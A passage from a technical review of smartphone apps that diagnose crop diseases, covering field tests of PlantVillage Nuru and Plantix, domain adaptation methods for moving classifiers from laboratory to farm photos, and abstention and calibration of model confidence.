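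For the test, an IITA expert chose 40 leaves for each of three problems (mosaic disease, brown streak and green mite damage), half with mild symptoms and half with pronounced ones. The team wiped the leaves clean, held the phone parallel to them and put up an umbrella if the sun was out. They ran the model on still photos and then live on the phone, recording the screen for ten seconds per leaf. The model drew a box only if its confidence was at least 85%.

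| Test material | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out photos from the training collection | 94.0% | 67.6% | about 0.79 | not given |
| Pronounced symptoms, photos | 91.9% | 39.3% | 0.54 | 80.6% |
| Pronounced symptoms, live video | 89.6% | 39.8% | 0.48 | 70.4% |
| Mild symptoms, photos | 75.0% | 16.8% | 0.26 | 43.2% |
| Mild symptoms, live video | 81.2% | 15.8% | 0.25 | 29.4% |

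Nearly all of the drop in performance was in recall. The model found about one in six diseased leaflets with mild symptoms. Precision fell much less, but the test included no healthy leaves, so precision reflects only how often the model confused one problem with another, not how often it would raise a false alarm on a healthy plant.

The accuracy and recall columns must measure different things, because a model that finds 39% of the diseased leaflets cannot be right about 81% of them. An expert reviewed the pictures to calculate accuracy, perhaps leaf by leaf or only for leaflets with a box. Recall is the better guide to how much disease the model missed.

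Switching from photos to live video reduced accuracy most for brown streak, from 73% to 35%. Ramcharan and colleagues suspect that motion blur and video compression obscured the symptoms, which are faint and spread over the leaf. Severity affected accuracy most for mosaic disease. Severe mosaic twists the leaf out of shape but mild mosaic does not, and the model often mistook mild cases for brown streak. Training on the clearest cases had not prepared the model for early ones, when a farmer could still do the most about the disease.

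### Fifty plants, six leaves each

Mrisho and colleagues tested the app itself on the 50 plants described in the previous section, with a researcher pointing a Huawei P10 at each leaf for ten seconds. Of the 15 plants for each problem, five had intermediate symptoms, five had mild ones, and five had unclear ones that could be mistaken for something else, such as a mineral deficiency. The table gives the share of single leaves on which Nuru matched the experts' diagnosis of the plant.

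| Condition of the plant | All leaves | Intermediate | Mild | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic disease | 59% | 83% | 37% | 57% |
| Brown streak | 21% | 27% | 13% | 23% |
| Green mite damage | 56% | 80% | 23% | 63% |
| No symptoms | 90% | | | |

Overall, Nuru was right on 49% of the leaves. This slightly understates its accuracy, because calling a symptomless leaf on a sick plant healthy counted as a mistake. But that does not explain the brown streak result. Nuru recognised the disease in 21% of the leaves, while the experts recognised it in 74% of the same leaves from photos.

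Nuru scored higher when it checked more leaves. Checking a second upper leaf raised its score for mosaic disease from 53% to 93%, and checking three lower leaves instead of one raised its score for brown streak from 33% to 53%. With three upper and three lower leaves, Nuru matched the experts on 93% of the plants with mosaic disease, 73% of those with brown streak and 93% of those with mite damage. The paper's abstract gives a range of 74% to 88% for six leaves, which does not fit these results. There were 15 plants per problem, so the 73% for brown streak means 11 plants, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nine-tenths. The developers adopted six leaves as the app's standard procedure.

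### How six leaves become one diagnosis

Mrisho and colleagues do not state how they combined the six leaf results for each plant, but their counts show that one leaf identified as brown streak must have been enough for a correct diagnosis, whatever the results for the other five. Nuru recognised brown streak on 19 of the 90 leaves from the brown streak plants. If a diagnosis had required two such leaves, Nuru could have correctly diagnosed at most nine plants (60%), but the reported figure is 11.

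That rule is generous to sick plants and harsh on healthy ones, because every extra leaf is another chance of a false alarm. Nuru was right on 90% of leaves without symptoms. If its mistakes on the six leaves of a healthy plant are independent, the chance of at least one is:

```
1 − 0.9^6 = 0.47
```

Nearly half of all healthy plants would get a diagnosis of disease. The same arithmetic shows what a stricter rule would cost.

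| | Flagged on one leaf | Flagged if one leaf of six is enough | Flagged if two leaves are needed | Reported for six leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic disease | 59% | 99% | 95% | 93% |
| Green mite damage | 56% | 99% | 94% | 93% |
| Brown streak | 21% | 76% | 37% | 73% |
| No symptoms (false alarm) | 10% | 47% | 11% | not reported |

Requiring two leaves to test positive would remove most of the false alarms and only slightly reduce detection of mosaic disease and mite damage. But it would halve detection of brown streak, which is probably why the any-leaf rule is used.

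The 47% is a rough upper figure because leaves on one plant share the same light and variety, so false alarms probably cluster on fewer plants. The 90% comes from only 30 leaves on five healthy plants. Nuru wrongly flagged three of those leaves, so the any-leaf rule would have wrongly diagnosed one, two or three of the plants. When the team showed Nuru photos of the same leaves on a laptop, it was right on 97%, which would reduce false alarms to about one plant in six. Five plants are far too few to settle the matter, and Mrisho and colleagues give no six-leaf score for them. They conclude that Nuru can be as effective as experts, but the evidence comes almost entirely from plants already known to be sick.

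The design favoured the app in other ways. Experts chose the plants, so the test included only problems that they had noticed and that Nuru had been trained to recognise. Farmers' fields also have nutrient shortages, mixed infections and infections without visible symptoms. Researchers who knew how to frame and focus a leaf held the phone. IITA's experts also supplied the reference diagnoses, so any habits the network had learned from their labels would have counted as correct. Several of the app's makers co-wrote the paper.

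### Nine phones and sixty people

To compare phones and people, the team used the 170 cassava photos with the experts' consensus diagnoses. The photos came from a farm in Mkuranga, south of Dar es Salaam, on the same coast as the training plots. The team pointed each phone at a laptop that showed the photos. The people saw each photo on a projector for 15 seconds and wrote down a code for what they saw. Each group had ten people.

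| Who or what gave the diagnosis | Correct on the 170 photos |
|---|---|
| Nuru, 2018 version, Samsung Galaxy 4 | 30% |
| Nuru, 2018 version, Tecno Camon CM | 34% |
| Nuru, 2018 version, Infinix Hot 5 | 41% |
| Nuru, 2018 version, Huawei P10 | 54% |
| Nuru, 2020 version, five phones | 62% to 68% |
| Researchers trained in cassava diseases | 86% |
| Extension officers, trained / untrained | 49% / 32% |
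| Farmers, trained / untrained | 23% / 12% |
| Answering "brown streak" every time | 41% |

In 2018, scores varied by 24 percentage points depending on the phone, and three of the four phones did no better than always giving the same answer (last row). The field test on the 50 plants used the Huawei P10, the best of the four, probably with the 2018 version. A farmer with one of the cheaper phones might have got much worse results than the six-leaf scores suggest.

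The 2020 version reduced the gap between phones to six points. Most of the phones had changed too, so the difference between the averages of 40% and 65% may not be due to the software alone. The Tecno Camon CM, the only phone in both rounds, went from 34% to 68%, which is good evidence that the software had improved a lot. Some of the gain may be specific to these photos if the developers studied the 2018 mistakes before retraining. The team did not repeat the field test with the new version.

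The human scores are low, and the test probably understates what people can do. In a field, an extension officer can turn a leaf over, look at the whole plant and ask the farmer about it, which they can't do with a projected photo. Untrained farmers did so much worse than the fixed answer that they probably did not know the disease names well enough to use the codes. In Busia County in western Kenya, 50 other farmers scored 30% on the same photos before any training, so the baseline also depends on where the people come from. The abstract again gives different ranges, 40% to 58% for officers and 18% to 31% for farmers.

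The Busia group also tested whether Nuru teaches its users. A training course raised the average score of 30 extension officers from 34.9% to 49.9%, while farmers gained about one point. Half of the officers then used the app on 100 plants over two weeks, and their average afterward was 50.5%. Any advantage Nuru gives officers seems to last only while they are using it.

*PlantVillage Nuru*, a project page from CGIAR, the international research network that funded the work, describes the app as twice as accurate as extension workers under field conditions. Mrisho and colleagues found a ratio that high only when they compared the 2020 version with untrained officers (65% to 32%), and that test used a laptop screen. Trained officers scored 49%, compared with averages of 40% for the 2018 version and 65% for the 2020 version.

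### Later tests and other apps

IITA later gave smartphones and training to 30 extension officers in Tanzania and Zambia. *Scaling of digital extension tools (PlantVillage NURU app)* (Wosula, Mbilinyi and colleagues, 2024) compared the officers' data with data that research experts collected. Both the app and the officers often misdiagnosed green mite damage, one of the two problems on which Nuru had scored 93% with six leaves, possibly because experts had picked the earlier plants for their mite damage. An officer walking through a field sees many plants without it, and any of them could produce a false alarm. Two of the project's five authors had also worked on the 2020 study, so this was not an independent test, but their closeness to the app makes the unfavourable result more believable.

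Plantix, made by the German company PEAT, is a much larger app and covers dozens of crops. Akinyemi, Fadele and colleagues tested it on farms in Ejigbo, Nigeria, without the company's involvement (*Exploring a Mobile Application for Pest and Disease Symptomatic Diagnosis*, 2023). They photographed one problem on each of seven crops, usually taking ten photos of each. Plantix correctly identified fall armyworm damage on maize, mosaic disease on cassava and sigatoka on plantain in all ten photos of each, and flea beetle damage on okra in nine of ten. It identified the problem in none of the 27 photos of damaged celosia, amaranth and roselle, three local vegetables that were probably missing from its database.

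Plantix was right in 39 of 40 cases on the crops it covered and in 39 of 67 overall, or 58%. It would have helped a farmer growing maize far more than one growing amaranth. Its one error on the covered crops was on an okra plant that also had another problem, which Plantix named. The high scores call for some caution because the researchers picked well-known problems with visible damage, and the app worked best when they held the phone within 2 cm of the plant.

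A larger test in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu produced lower scores. The plant health organisation CABI and its partners had supplied 52,000 new training images for 19 diseases. Their experts then tried Plantix on 900 cases from the 2019 monsoon season, and the app was right in about 51%, according to the PlantwisePlus Blog, which CABI runs. After a small adjustment to its confidence setting, the app returned a list of up to three diagnoses. The correct one was first in 75% of cases and somewhere on the list in 80%. If the adjustment only moved a cut-off, it did not change which diagnosis the network ranked first, so either the app had previously withheld the extra correct answers or the percentages cover different sets of photos. CABI was a partner in the project, so this result is not independent either.

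*Development of a Cacao Disease Identification and Management App Using Deep Learning* (Pagaduan, 2026) describes an offline app for farmers in the Philippines that showed a similar gap. The model was 96.9% accurate on validation photos, but in field testing the app agreed with cacao technicians 84.2% of the time.

### Photos that farmers took themselves

In all of these tests, the people who took the photos or held the phone were researchers, technicians or officers with training. Tests of accuracy on farmers' photos with checked diagnoses are very rare, although the photos exist in enormous numbers. Plantix's *The dataset behind the diagnoses* puts the company's collection at more than 150 million field images. The page also lists selected independent studies of the app, but it describes none of them as a test of accuracy on farmers' photos. One compares 17 apps and gives Plantix 4.56 out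 of 5, but that is an overall quality rating.

Hampf, Nendel and colleagues (2021), in *Biotic Yield Losses in the Southern Amazon, Brazil*, came closest to such a test. Two of the four authors worked for PEAT, which makes Plantix, and the team mapped crop diseases using photos that Plantix users had taken in two Brazilian states. After removing ornamental plants and repeated shots, they had 44,926 photos. They kept only the 15,921 (35%) for which the networks had a confidence of at least 0.5 in both the crop and the disease.

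The study also reports precision and recall of about 91%, but those scores come from a different set of images. That set combined photos from users and agronomists, all labelled by agronomists or other plant experts, and a third of it was used for testing. Nobody checked the diagnoses for the 15,921 photos in the map. Hampf and colleagues note that nine of the ten soybean problems the software diagnosed most often are known to be common in the region. This makes the overall pattern plausible, but it doesn't show how often individual users got the right answer. The FarmerChat figures from Ganesh and colleagues don't show this either.

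The Ugandan project behind the iCassava photos had set out to fill this gap. When it had about 4,800 images and was preparing to expand to 200 participants, the US National Academies listed two of its open questions: how accurate conclusions from such photos can be, and how useful a diagnosis app would be to smallholders. The contest that followed did not test classifiers on photos sent in for a diagnosis.

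### Is a weak tool better than none?

Defenders can reply that these apps should be compared with the advice farmers get now, which is often none. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) reports that Kenya has about one public extension officer for every 5,000 farmers, and that government officers reach only 10% of farm households in India. Shops that sell seed and chemicals provide some advice, but they earn money from what they recommend. By comparison, an app that is right on 65% of photos looks good, particularly when trained officers are right on 49% and farmers on far fewer.

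Nuru's usefulness depends on what the farmer does with its diagnosis. In a field of 100 cassava plants, half of them with mosaic disease, the infection rate would be close to the 49% average that surveys found in Côte d'Ivoire. If Nuru detected 93% of the infected plants, its six-leaf score, and wrongly flagged 47% of the healthy ones, it would pass about 30 plants as healthy, of which three or four would be infected. A farmer who took cuttings only from those 30 would start the next crop with about 12% infected stems, compared with 50% if the plants were chosen at random. The false alarms would do little harm here, since the farmer could still harvest the roots of the healthy plants that the app rejected.

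In a field where only five plants in 100 are infected, however, the app would flag about 49, and about 45 of those would be healthy. A farmer who pulled up every flagged plant would lose more that season than one who had no app and left everything standing. The app's score on photos is the same in both cases, so it is weak evidence for or against the defence.

*Perception and adoption by cassava farmers of the PlantVillage Nuru application* (Adjéi, Traoré and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 146 farmers in Côte d'Ivoire, drawn from the app's list of users, and with six technicians and project staff. Only 45% of the farmers had adopted the app. Checking the health of the field was by far the most common use (98%), and 52% used it to choose healthy cuttings. All the farmers considered the app reliable, but the study did not test whether it was. Their trust makes false alarms more harmful,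 because a farmer who doubted the app might look again before pulling up a plant.

Access also limits how much any tool can improve on existing advice. In the Ivorian study, 65% cited the lack of a smartphone as an obstacle, even though the project had handed some out. Hampf and colleagues report that attempts to distribute such an app in Nigeria "basically failed" for the same reason. Farmers with smartphones face barriers too. In *Adoption and Limitations of Smartphone Plant Disease Identification Apps*, Ogunjinmi, Oyedare and colleagues (2026) surveyed 150 farmers in Nigeria's Oyo State who all had the use of a smartphone. Of these, 79 had never tried a disease app, and the same number had never heard of one. Poor connections and the price of data ranked as the biggest constraints, followed by doubts about the accuracy of the diagnoses.

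A correct diagnosis helps only if the farmer can get the remedy. Pethe describes a Kenyan farmer whose app correctly identifies fall armyworm but recommends a spray she cannot afford. For cassava viruses the remedy is clean planting material. Adjéi and colleagues report a shortage of it in Côte d'Ivoire, where most farmers replant their own or their neighbours' cuttings. IITA has linked Nuru to SeedTracker, which shows farmers the nearest source of healthy stems.

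## Training methods that reduce the loss

An update doubled Nuru's score on one phone, so developers can recover some of the lost accuracy without asking farmers to do anything differently. The training methods for this differ mainly in which photos they need from the place where the classifier will be used. Some need none, some need undiagnosed photos, and some need a few diagnosed ones.

### Methods that need nothing from the new farm

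The easiest method is augmentation, in which the training program can randomly change a photo's orientation or brightness each time it uses the photo. The label stays the same, so orientation and brightness become less useful as shortcuts. In the tests on three Bangladeshi rice collections, Paul found that augmentation raised average macro-F1 on an unfamiliar collection from 0.436 to 0.506. It improved the results for 15 of the 18 combinations of network, training collection and test collection.

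The gain is less certain than Paul's significance test suggests. The test ranks the changes by size and adds up the ranks of the gains. Paul reports a total of 120, the sum of the numbers from 1 to 15, so the calculation seems to have left out the three combinations that did not improve. The largest gain, 0.41, came from a network trained on field images and tested on studio photos, the opposite of what a farmer needs. Without it, the average gain is about 0.05.

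Augmentation helps only with the differences between laboratory and field photographs that it simulates. The peach networks that lost 0.211 in the Spanish orchard were trained with augmentation, but Cánovas-Rodríguez and colleagues changed brightness and contrast by at most 8% and rotated the leaves by at most 10 degrees. Stronger colour changes risk hiding or imitating yellowing, which is itself a symptom. Recolouring also cannot make one tomato variety look like another.

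Developers can also cut the leaf out of a laboratory image and paste it onto a photo of soil or foliage. If they choose the backgrounds at random, the background no longer predicts the disease, but the leaf keeps the lighting and blur of the original image. Molhi and colleagues tried a simpler version that used blurred noise instead of real scenes. Each training batch was one third original photos, one third leaves on a black background and one third leaves on noise. Accuracy on ordinary PlantVillage images fell slightly, from 99.13% to 98.97%. The team did not test the network on field images, so the benefit on farms is unknown.

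Some researchers generate new images instead. Nogami and colleagues describe LeafGAN, a program that adds disease symptoms to photos of healthy leaves. They argue that such programs cannot make up for large differences between farms, because the generated images are only as varied as the photos used to train the program.

Adding images from other field datasets makes the training data more varied. Ahmad, Gamal and Saraswat (2023), in *Toward Generalization of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Identification*, trained and tested five networks on five maize collections. Combining PlantVillage with images from PlantDoc or from CD&S, the team's own field collection, gave accuracies of 77.50% to 80.33%. Training on CD&S with the backgrounds removed gave the best result, 81.60%. The results are too close to rank, and both approaches were tested across image collections, with no split by farm.

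Training on images from several sources doesn't always help. Paul trained networks on two of the rice collections and tested them on the third, and performance did not recover. Paul did not investigate why. The cause may be a problem that Noyan raised about extensions of PlantVillage, where a class comes mostly from one source and the network can learn to recognize the source instead of the disease. The safest additions are therefore field collections that each cover most of the diseases.

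Large pretrained models also need no target photos, but they helped far less than field images did in AgriPath and hardly at all in Paul's rice tests.

### Learning from undiagnosed photos

Photos without a diagnosis are easy to collect in a new district. Unsupervised adaptation uses them alongside labelled source photos. It trains the network to diagnose the source photos while producing similar features for both sets, so that what it learns about diagnosis also applies to the target photos.

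Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *From Laboratory to Field*, built a network of this kind called MSUN. The source was PlantVillage, and the targets were four other collections whose labels the network did not use in training.

1. A ResNet-50 turns a batch of source photos and an equally large batch of target photos into features. Four small branches with different filter sizes then process the features, some to capture fine detail and others the whole leaf.

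2. The current network classifies the target photos. Its confidences serve as provisional labels, called pseudo-labels. A photo with 70% confidence in rust and 30% in scab counts as 0.7 of a rust photo and 0.3 of a scab photo.

3. For each disease, the program calculates the average features of the source photos and of the target photos, and measures the gap between the two averages:

```
gap = average over classes c of
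      | sum of w_ic × φ(source photo i)  −  sum of w_jc × φ(target photo j) |²
```

Here φ is a transformation of the features that lets the comparison detect differences in spread as well as in the average. The weight w_jc is the classifier's confidence that target photo j belongs to class c, divided by the total of its confidence in c over all target photos, so the weights for each class add up to 1. Source photos get their weights from their true labels.

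4. The program changes the network's weights to reduce a total made up of three parts:

```
total = error on the source photos + λ × gap + γ × uncertainty on the target photos
```

The uncertainty is the entropy of the network's confidences, −Σ c_k log c_k, where c_k is its confidence in class k. It is highest when the confidence is spread evenly over the classes. Reducing this entropy pushes the network towards definite answers on the field photos. The setting λ starts at 0 and rises during training because the early pseudo-labels are poor.

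Wu and colleagues report accuracy on each target collection for a ResNet-50 with and without adaptation. The last column gives the unweighted average of the per-class scores before and after adaptation.

| Target collection | Classes | Without adaptation | MSUN | Average of the class scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlantDoc | 27 | 30.78% | 56.06% | not reported |
| Apple | 3 | 39.27% | 72.31% | 38.2% to 73.0% |
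| Maize | 4 | 75.96% | 96.78% | 81.6% to 89.7% |
| Tomato | 5 | 21.46% | 50.58% | 21.7% to 45.0% |

The maize gain is probably much smaller than the 21 points reported, since the class scores rise by only eight points on average. Maize classifiers also seem to transfer easily to field photographs, because the unadapted network already came close to the accuracy Ahmad and colleagues got from mixed training.

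MSUN's 25-point gain on PlantDoc also overstates how much it would help a farmer. Wu and colleagues give separate results for six crops, apparently from runs in which the network chose only among one crop's classes. In these results, MSUN gained about 12 points on average, ranging from 4 for apple to 19 for tomato. Much of the 25-point gain must therefore come from telling crops apart, and a farmer already knows which crop is in the field.

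### When the model's own guesses serve as labels

MSUN barely raised accuracy on tomato late blight, from 1.25% before adaptation to 3.28% (about 18 of 561 photos) after it. The pseudo-labels are the likely reason. If the starting network mislabels nearly every late blight photo, the method pulls those photos' features towards the wrong disease. Reducing the uncertainty then raises the network's confidence in the wrong label. Using confidences in place of firm labels reduces this effect but cannot correct the labels when the starting predictions are wrong.

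Adaptation can make a network less accurate than it was before. DSAN, an earlier method that, like MSUN, aligns laboratory and field images disease by disease, lowered accuracy on tomato Septoria leaf spot from 6.36% to 0.29%. MSUN raised it to 80.79% on the same photos. Without labelled field photos, a developer could not tell whether adaptation had raised or lowered accuracy.

Paul tested adaptive batch normalisation, a simpler method that uses no pseudo-labels. Many networks contain layers that rescale each feature by its average and spread in the training photos, and this method recalculates those figures from the target photos. It lowered ResNet-50's macro-F1 on all six pairs of collections, by 0.119 on average. EfficientNet-B0's macro-F1 fell by 0.060, while MobileNetV2's rose by 0.013. The losses tended to be larger where the mix of diseases differed more between the training and target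 photos.

For example, suppose a feature measures brown spots and equals 1 on sick leaves and 0 on healthy ones. If half the training leaves are sick, the average is 0.5, and healthy leaves are 0.5 below it. On a farm where a tenth of the leaves are sick, the average is 0.1, so healthy leaves are only 0.1 below it. If the network treats values above the average as disease, a little dust or shadow is now enough to cause a false alarm. The method has treated a real difference in how many leaves are sick as a difference in cameras, and removed it.

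Later work uses more varied sources. *A multi-source domain feature adaptation network for potato disease recognition* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) aligns each of several source datasets separately with unlabelled potato photos from the field. This avoids averaging the sources together, but it still depends on what the network can already recognise.

### Ten diagnosed photos of each disease

Nogami and colleagues assume that a developer can get a few labelled photos from the place of use. They used the Japanese collection of cucumber, tomato and eggplant photos, in which the test fields differ from the training fields for most diseases. They gave the network ten random photos of each class from the test fields, left those photos out of the test, and compared several ways of using them.

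Their own method, TMPS, belongs to metric learning, which trains a network to place photos of the same disease close together and photos of different diseases far apart. For every training photo x, the program draws one comparison photo from each class, x_1 to x_c. The network turns each photo into a list of numbers f, and the program converts the distances between the lists into shares that add up to 1:

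```
P_i = exp( −|f(x) − f(x_i)|² ) / sum over all classes j of exp( −|f(x) − f(x_j)|² )
```

Suppose the squared distances from photo x to the comparison photos of early blight, late blight and healthy leaves are 1, 2 and 4. Each class's share is e^(−squared distance) divided by the sum of these values for all three classes, which gives 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. The error is −log of the correct class's share, so it is 0.35 if x shows early blight and 1.35 if it shows late blight. In the second case, training moves x closer to the late blight photo and away from the others. The program adds this error to the usual classification error.

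Ordinary random drawing would hardly ever pick one of the ten target photos for comparison. For cucumber mosaic, which has 26,861 source photos, it would do so about once in 2,700 draws. TMPS therefore draws the comparison photo from the ten target photos with probability p, and from the source photos otherwise. Nogami and colleagues tried a range of values of p, and 0.7 gave the best score for all three crops. They suspect that higher values make the network fit the ten photos too closely.

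The table gives macro-F1 on the test fields. Joint training uses the source and target photos together. Fine-tuning trains the network on the source photos, then adjusts only its last layer on the target photos. The figures in brackets are the points gained per labelled target photo.

| Crop | Labelled target photos | Source photos only | Joint training | Fine-tuning | TMPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
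| Cucumber | 110 | 47.7 | 64.9 (0.16) | 68.4 (0.19) | 77.2 (0.27) |
| Tomato | 120 | 61.5 | 72.1 (0.09) | 77.1 (0.13) | 78.3 (0.14) |
| Eggplant | 70 | 75.5 | 81.9 (0.09) | 84.5 (0.13) | 85.2 (0.14) |

Metric learning without the prioritised draws raised the cucumber score by only 1.4 points and lowered the eggplant score by 4.5, so the gain comes from the target photos and the emphasis on them. With the prioritised draws, F1 rose from 1.7 to 78.9 for bacterial spot on cucumber and from 3.8 to 85.4 for grey mould.

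Fine-tuning provides most of the benefit of TMPS. On tomato and eggplant, TMPS scores about one point higher, but fine-tuning did clearly better on three tomato diseases, including late blight (83.0 against 71.2). Fine-tuning is also quicker and does not require the source photos. For a new crop, it is the sensible first attempt, with TMPS as the next step if the classifier still scores badly on important diseases.

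Both methods depend on correct labels for the few target photos. With p at 0.7, each of a class's ten target photos is the comparison in 7% of draws for that class. A single source photo of cucumber mosaic is the comparison in about 0.001%, so one mislabelled target photo has as much influence as several thousand mislabelled source photos. An expert panel or a PCR test is worth paying for, since a whole crop needs only about a hundred diagnoses.

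### A few photos from one orchard

In the peach study, Cánovas-Rodríguez and colleagues fine-tuned their 14 networks on about 143 labelled leaves from the commercial orchard in Spain and tested them on the remaining 37. Retraining every layer raised the average macro-F1 from 0.58 to 0.72, or about 0.10 points per training leaf on the 100-point scale of the table above. The best network, EfficientNetB3 with an added attention module, reached 0.93, which corresponds to 35 of the 37 leaves correct, up from 30.

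Retraining only the last layer worked well in Japan but failed in Spain, where average macro-F1 fell to 0.41, worse than with no adaptation. The Japanese networks had already trained on tens of thousands of field images of the crop, so their features probably suited the task and only the cutoffs needed adjusting. The Spanish peach networks had trained on only about 1,100 leaves from public photos. A developer with a small source collection will probably need to retrain more of the network.

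The orchard scores are probably too high. The team compared three adaptation strategies for each of 14 networks on the same 37 leaves, so the best result is partly luck. The photos also came from two campaigns. The earlier one, in 2024, supplied 73 of the 107 healthy leaves and none of the damaged ones, so a network could identify many healthy leaves by recognising the 2024 photos. PlantVillage has the same shortcut, and a network fine-tuned on local photos learns it as readily as it learns symptoms.

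The Japanese result has a milder version of this problem. The ten photos were chosen at random from all those available from the test fields, whereas an extension officer who takes ten photos of a disease on one visit will get one variety, one stage of infection and one afternoon's light. Taking two photos on each of five farms would be closer to what Nogami and colleagues tested. They did not report results for any other number of photos, so their figures do not show where the gains level off.

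### Why a gain on PlantDoc may not reach a new district

Much of the research on adaptation uses PlantDoc as the target dataset. *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation with Local Evidence Calibration for Few-Shot Plant Disease Recognition*, a 2026 paper on adapting CLIP with a few labelled images per class, tests distribution shift only on the PlantDoc classes that also occur in PlantVillage. This leaves out one of the main difficulties of a new district, where some diseases will be unfamiliar to the classifier.

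PlantDoc's photos are also easier to work with than a farmer's. Wu and colleagues used the version already cropped to the leaves and discarded images with obvious errors, such as boxes around apples, keeping 5,601 of 8,897. An app receives a farmer's photo without this cropping and checking.

A network adapted to PlantDoc has learned the features of PlantDoc's web images. The crop varieties, phones and mix of diseases are different in a new district, so the adaptation has to be repeated with local photos. Wu and colleagues tested values of λ and γ by measuring accuracy on PlantDoc, and the best values there may not be the best elsewhere. Choosing values for a new district would take labelled photos, which the method is meant to make unnecessary.

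The rice results suggest that gains transfer unevenly. Paul's augmentation raised the score by 0.41 in one combination and slightly lowered it in another, although all three collections came from one country. To know whether a method helps in a district, a developer has to adapt the network with photos from some farms there and test it on photos from others. Of the methods here, only those of Nogami and colleagues had a large test on separate fields, and those fields were research sites.

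### What training cannot add

None of these methods can train a network to name a disease that is missing from all its labelled photos. Most adaptation methods assume that the source and target photos cover the same diseases. If a new disease appears among the target photos, a method like MSUN spreads those photos over the known diseases and pulls their features towards those of the known diseases. *Open Set Self and Across Domain Adaptation for Tomato Disease Recognition* proposes open-set adaptation, which lets the network set aside target photos that belong to no known class, but someone still has to identify the disease.

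A network may need only a few labelled examples of each new disease. In *From laboratory to field*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a network on photos of insect pests, then gave it one or five labelled photos of each of several crop diseases it had not been trained on. It correctly classified 63.95% of new photos with one example per disease and 80.13% with five. In tests of this kind, the network chooses among only a few classes at a time, commonly five, so the scores would be much lower across all 43 classes in the collection. The disease photos came partly from the internet and public datasets, so the test does not show how well the method works on unfamiliar farms.

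Adaptation can also weaken a network's ability to recognise diseases that are absent when the field photos are collected. The Spanish orchard had no bacterial spot or mite damage at that time, so the team fine-tuned the network on only the other four classes. This training did not reward recognising bacterial spot, which could arrive the following spring. Joint training and TMPS reduce this risk by keeping some source photos of every disease in the training.

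Similar symptoms limit a classifier's accuracy however much it is trained. After Molhi and colleagues' background training, most of the remaining errors were between similar tomato diseases such as early blight and target spot, even on clean laboratory images. If two diseases look identical in a photo and one accounts for 60% of their cases, no classifier can be right more than 60% of the time on that pair, even after training on ten labelled photos from the district.

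## How a model can decide when not to answer

When two diseases look the same on a leaf, training cannot teach a classifier to tell them apart, but a developer can program it to decline to answer. This is called abstention. According to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which traces the idea to work by Chow in 1957, a human expert or a stronger model can then take over the case, or someone can collect more data. For a farmer, that usually means a visit from an extension officer or more photos.

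### When an answer is worth giving

Whether to abstain depends on what a mistake costs. Let p be the chance that the diagnosis is right, W the cost of acting on a wrong one, and R the cost of a referral. If a right answer costs nothing, answering has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, so the model should answer only if:

```
(1 − p) × W < R, which means p > 1 − R / W
```

If a wrong treatment costs 50 and a referral costs 10, the model should answer only when p, the probability that its diagnosis is correct, is above 80%. If the nearest officer is two weeks away and the delay raises the cost of a referral to 25, the threshold drops to 50%.

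A single confidence threshold is not enough when some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose a potato leaf is 85% likely to be healthy and 15% likely to have late blight. Missing the blight costs 400, because it spreads, while an unnecessary spray costs 30 and a referral costs 10. The expected cost of answering "healthy" is 0.15 × 400 = 60, and that of answering "late blight" is 0.85 × 30 = 25.50. Referral is therefore the cheapest option, even though the classifier's confidence in "healthy" is above 80%.

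The rule requires the true probability that an answer is right, but the model outputs only its confidence. At a stated confidence of 90%, the expected cost of answering is 0.1 × 50 = 5, half the cost of a referral, so the model answers. If such answers are right only 60% of the time on field photos, the expected cost is actually 0.4 × 50 = 20, twice that of a referral. The rule then makes the wrong choice on all of these photos, and the farmer sees no sign of the error.

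### Measuring whether confidence can be trusted

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 answers given with 90% confidence are correct. To check this, developers sort test photos into bands by confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the accuracy. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE):

```
ECE = sum over bands of (photos in band / all photos) × | accuracy in band − average confidence in band |
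```

Suppose a model's average confidence is 95% on 60 of 100 photos, and it gets 80% of them right. On the other 40, its average confidence is 60%, and it gets 55% right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

A low ECE does not mean high accuracy, as *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) warns. A program that gave every photo the same diagnosis, with a confidence equal to that disease's share of the photos, would have an ECE of zero.

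The most detailed test on plant diseases comes from Xiang, Shi and Zhu (2026), in *Quantifying the reliability gap in cross-domain plant disease classification*. They trained a ResNet-50 on the 21 PlantVillage classes that they could match in PlantDoc, then tested it on 2,081 PlantDoc leaves. On PlantVillage images, its accuracy was 99.73% and its average confidence was 99.82%. On PlantDoc, its accuracy was 32.05%, its average confidence was 79.76%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.4771. It classified one maize leaf with grey leaf spot as northern leaf blight at 99.99998% confidence.

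The ECE of 0.4771 exactly equals the gap between average confidence and accuracy. This can happen only if the calibration errors in the different confidence bands are all in the same direction, so accuracy did not exceed confidence in any band. A developer could not have found a range of confidence in which the network's scores were reliable.

Models that answer in words also need checking. *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026) compared how often two such models labelled a case as high risk with how common the only urgent disease was. Qwen used the label much more often than the disease occurred, which would have triggered too many interventions. A model that matched the true rate could still label the wrong plants, so passing this check does not show that a model's labels are reliable.

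### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction divides every score by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax formula turns the scores into confidences:

```
confidence in class k = exp(s_k / T) / sum over all classes j of exp(s_j / T)
```

A temperature above 1 evens out the confidences without changing which class comes first, so accuracy stays the same. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest average of −log(confidence in the correct class) on diagnosed photos that the network did not train on.

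The table applies three temperatures from Xiang and colleagues' tests to the tomato leaf with scores of 5, 3 and 1.

| Temperature | Where the value came from | Early blight | Late blight | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No correction | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1.18 | PlantVillage images | 82.1% | 15.1% | 2.8% |
| 1.54 | 199 PlantDoc images | 74.2% | 20.3% | 5.5% |
| 4.10 | PlantDoc images, for five networks averaged | 50.2% | 30.8% | 18.9% |

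At a confidence threshold of 80%, the model would still answer with the temperature fitted on laboratory images, but not with either of the two temperatures fitted on PlantDoc.

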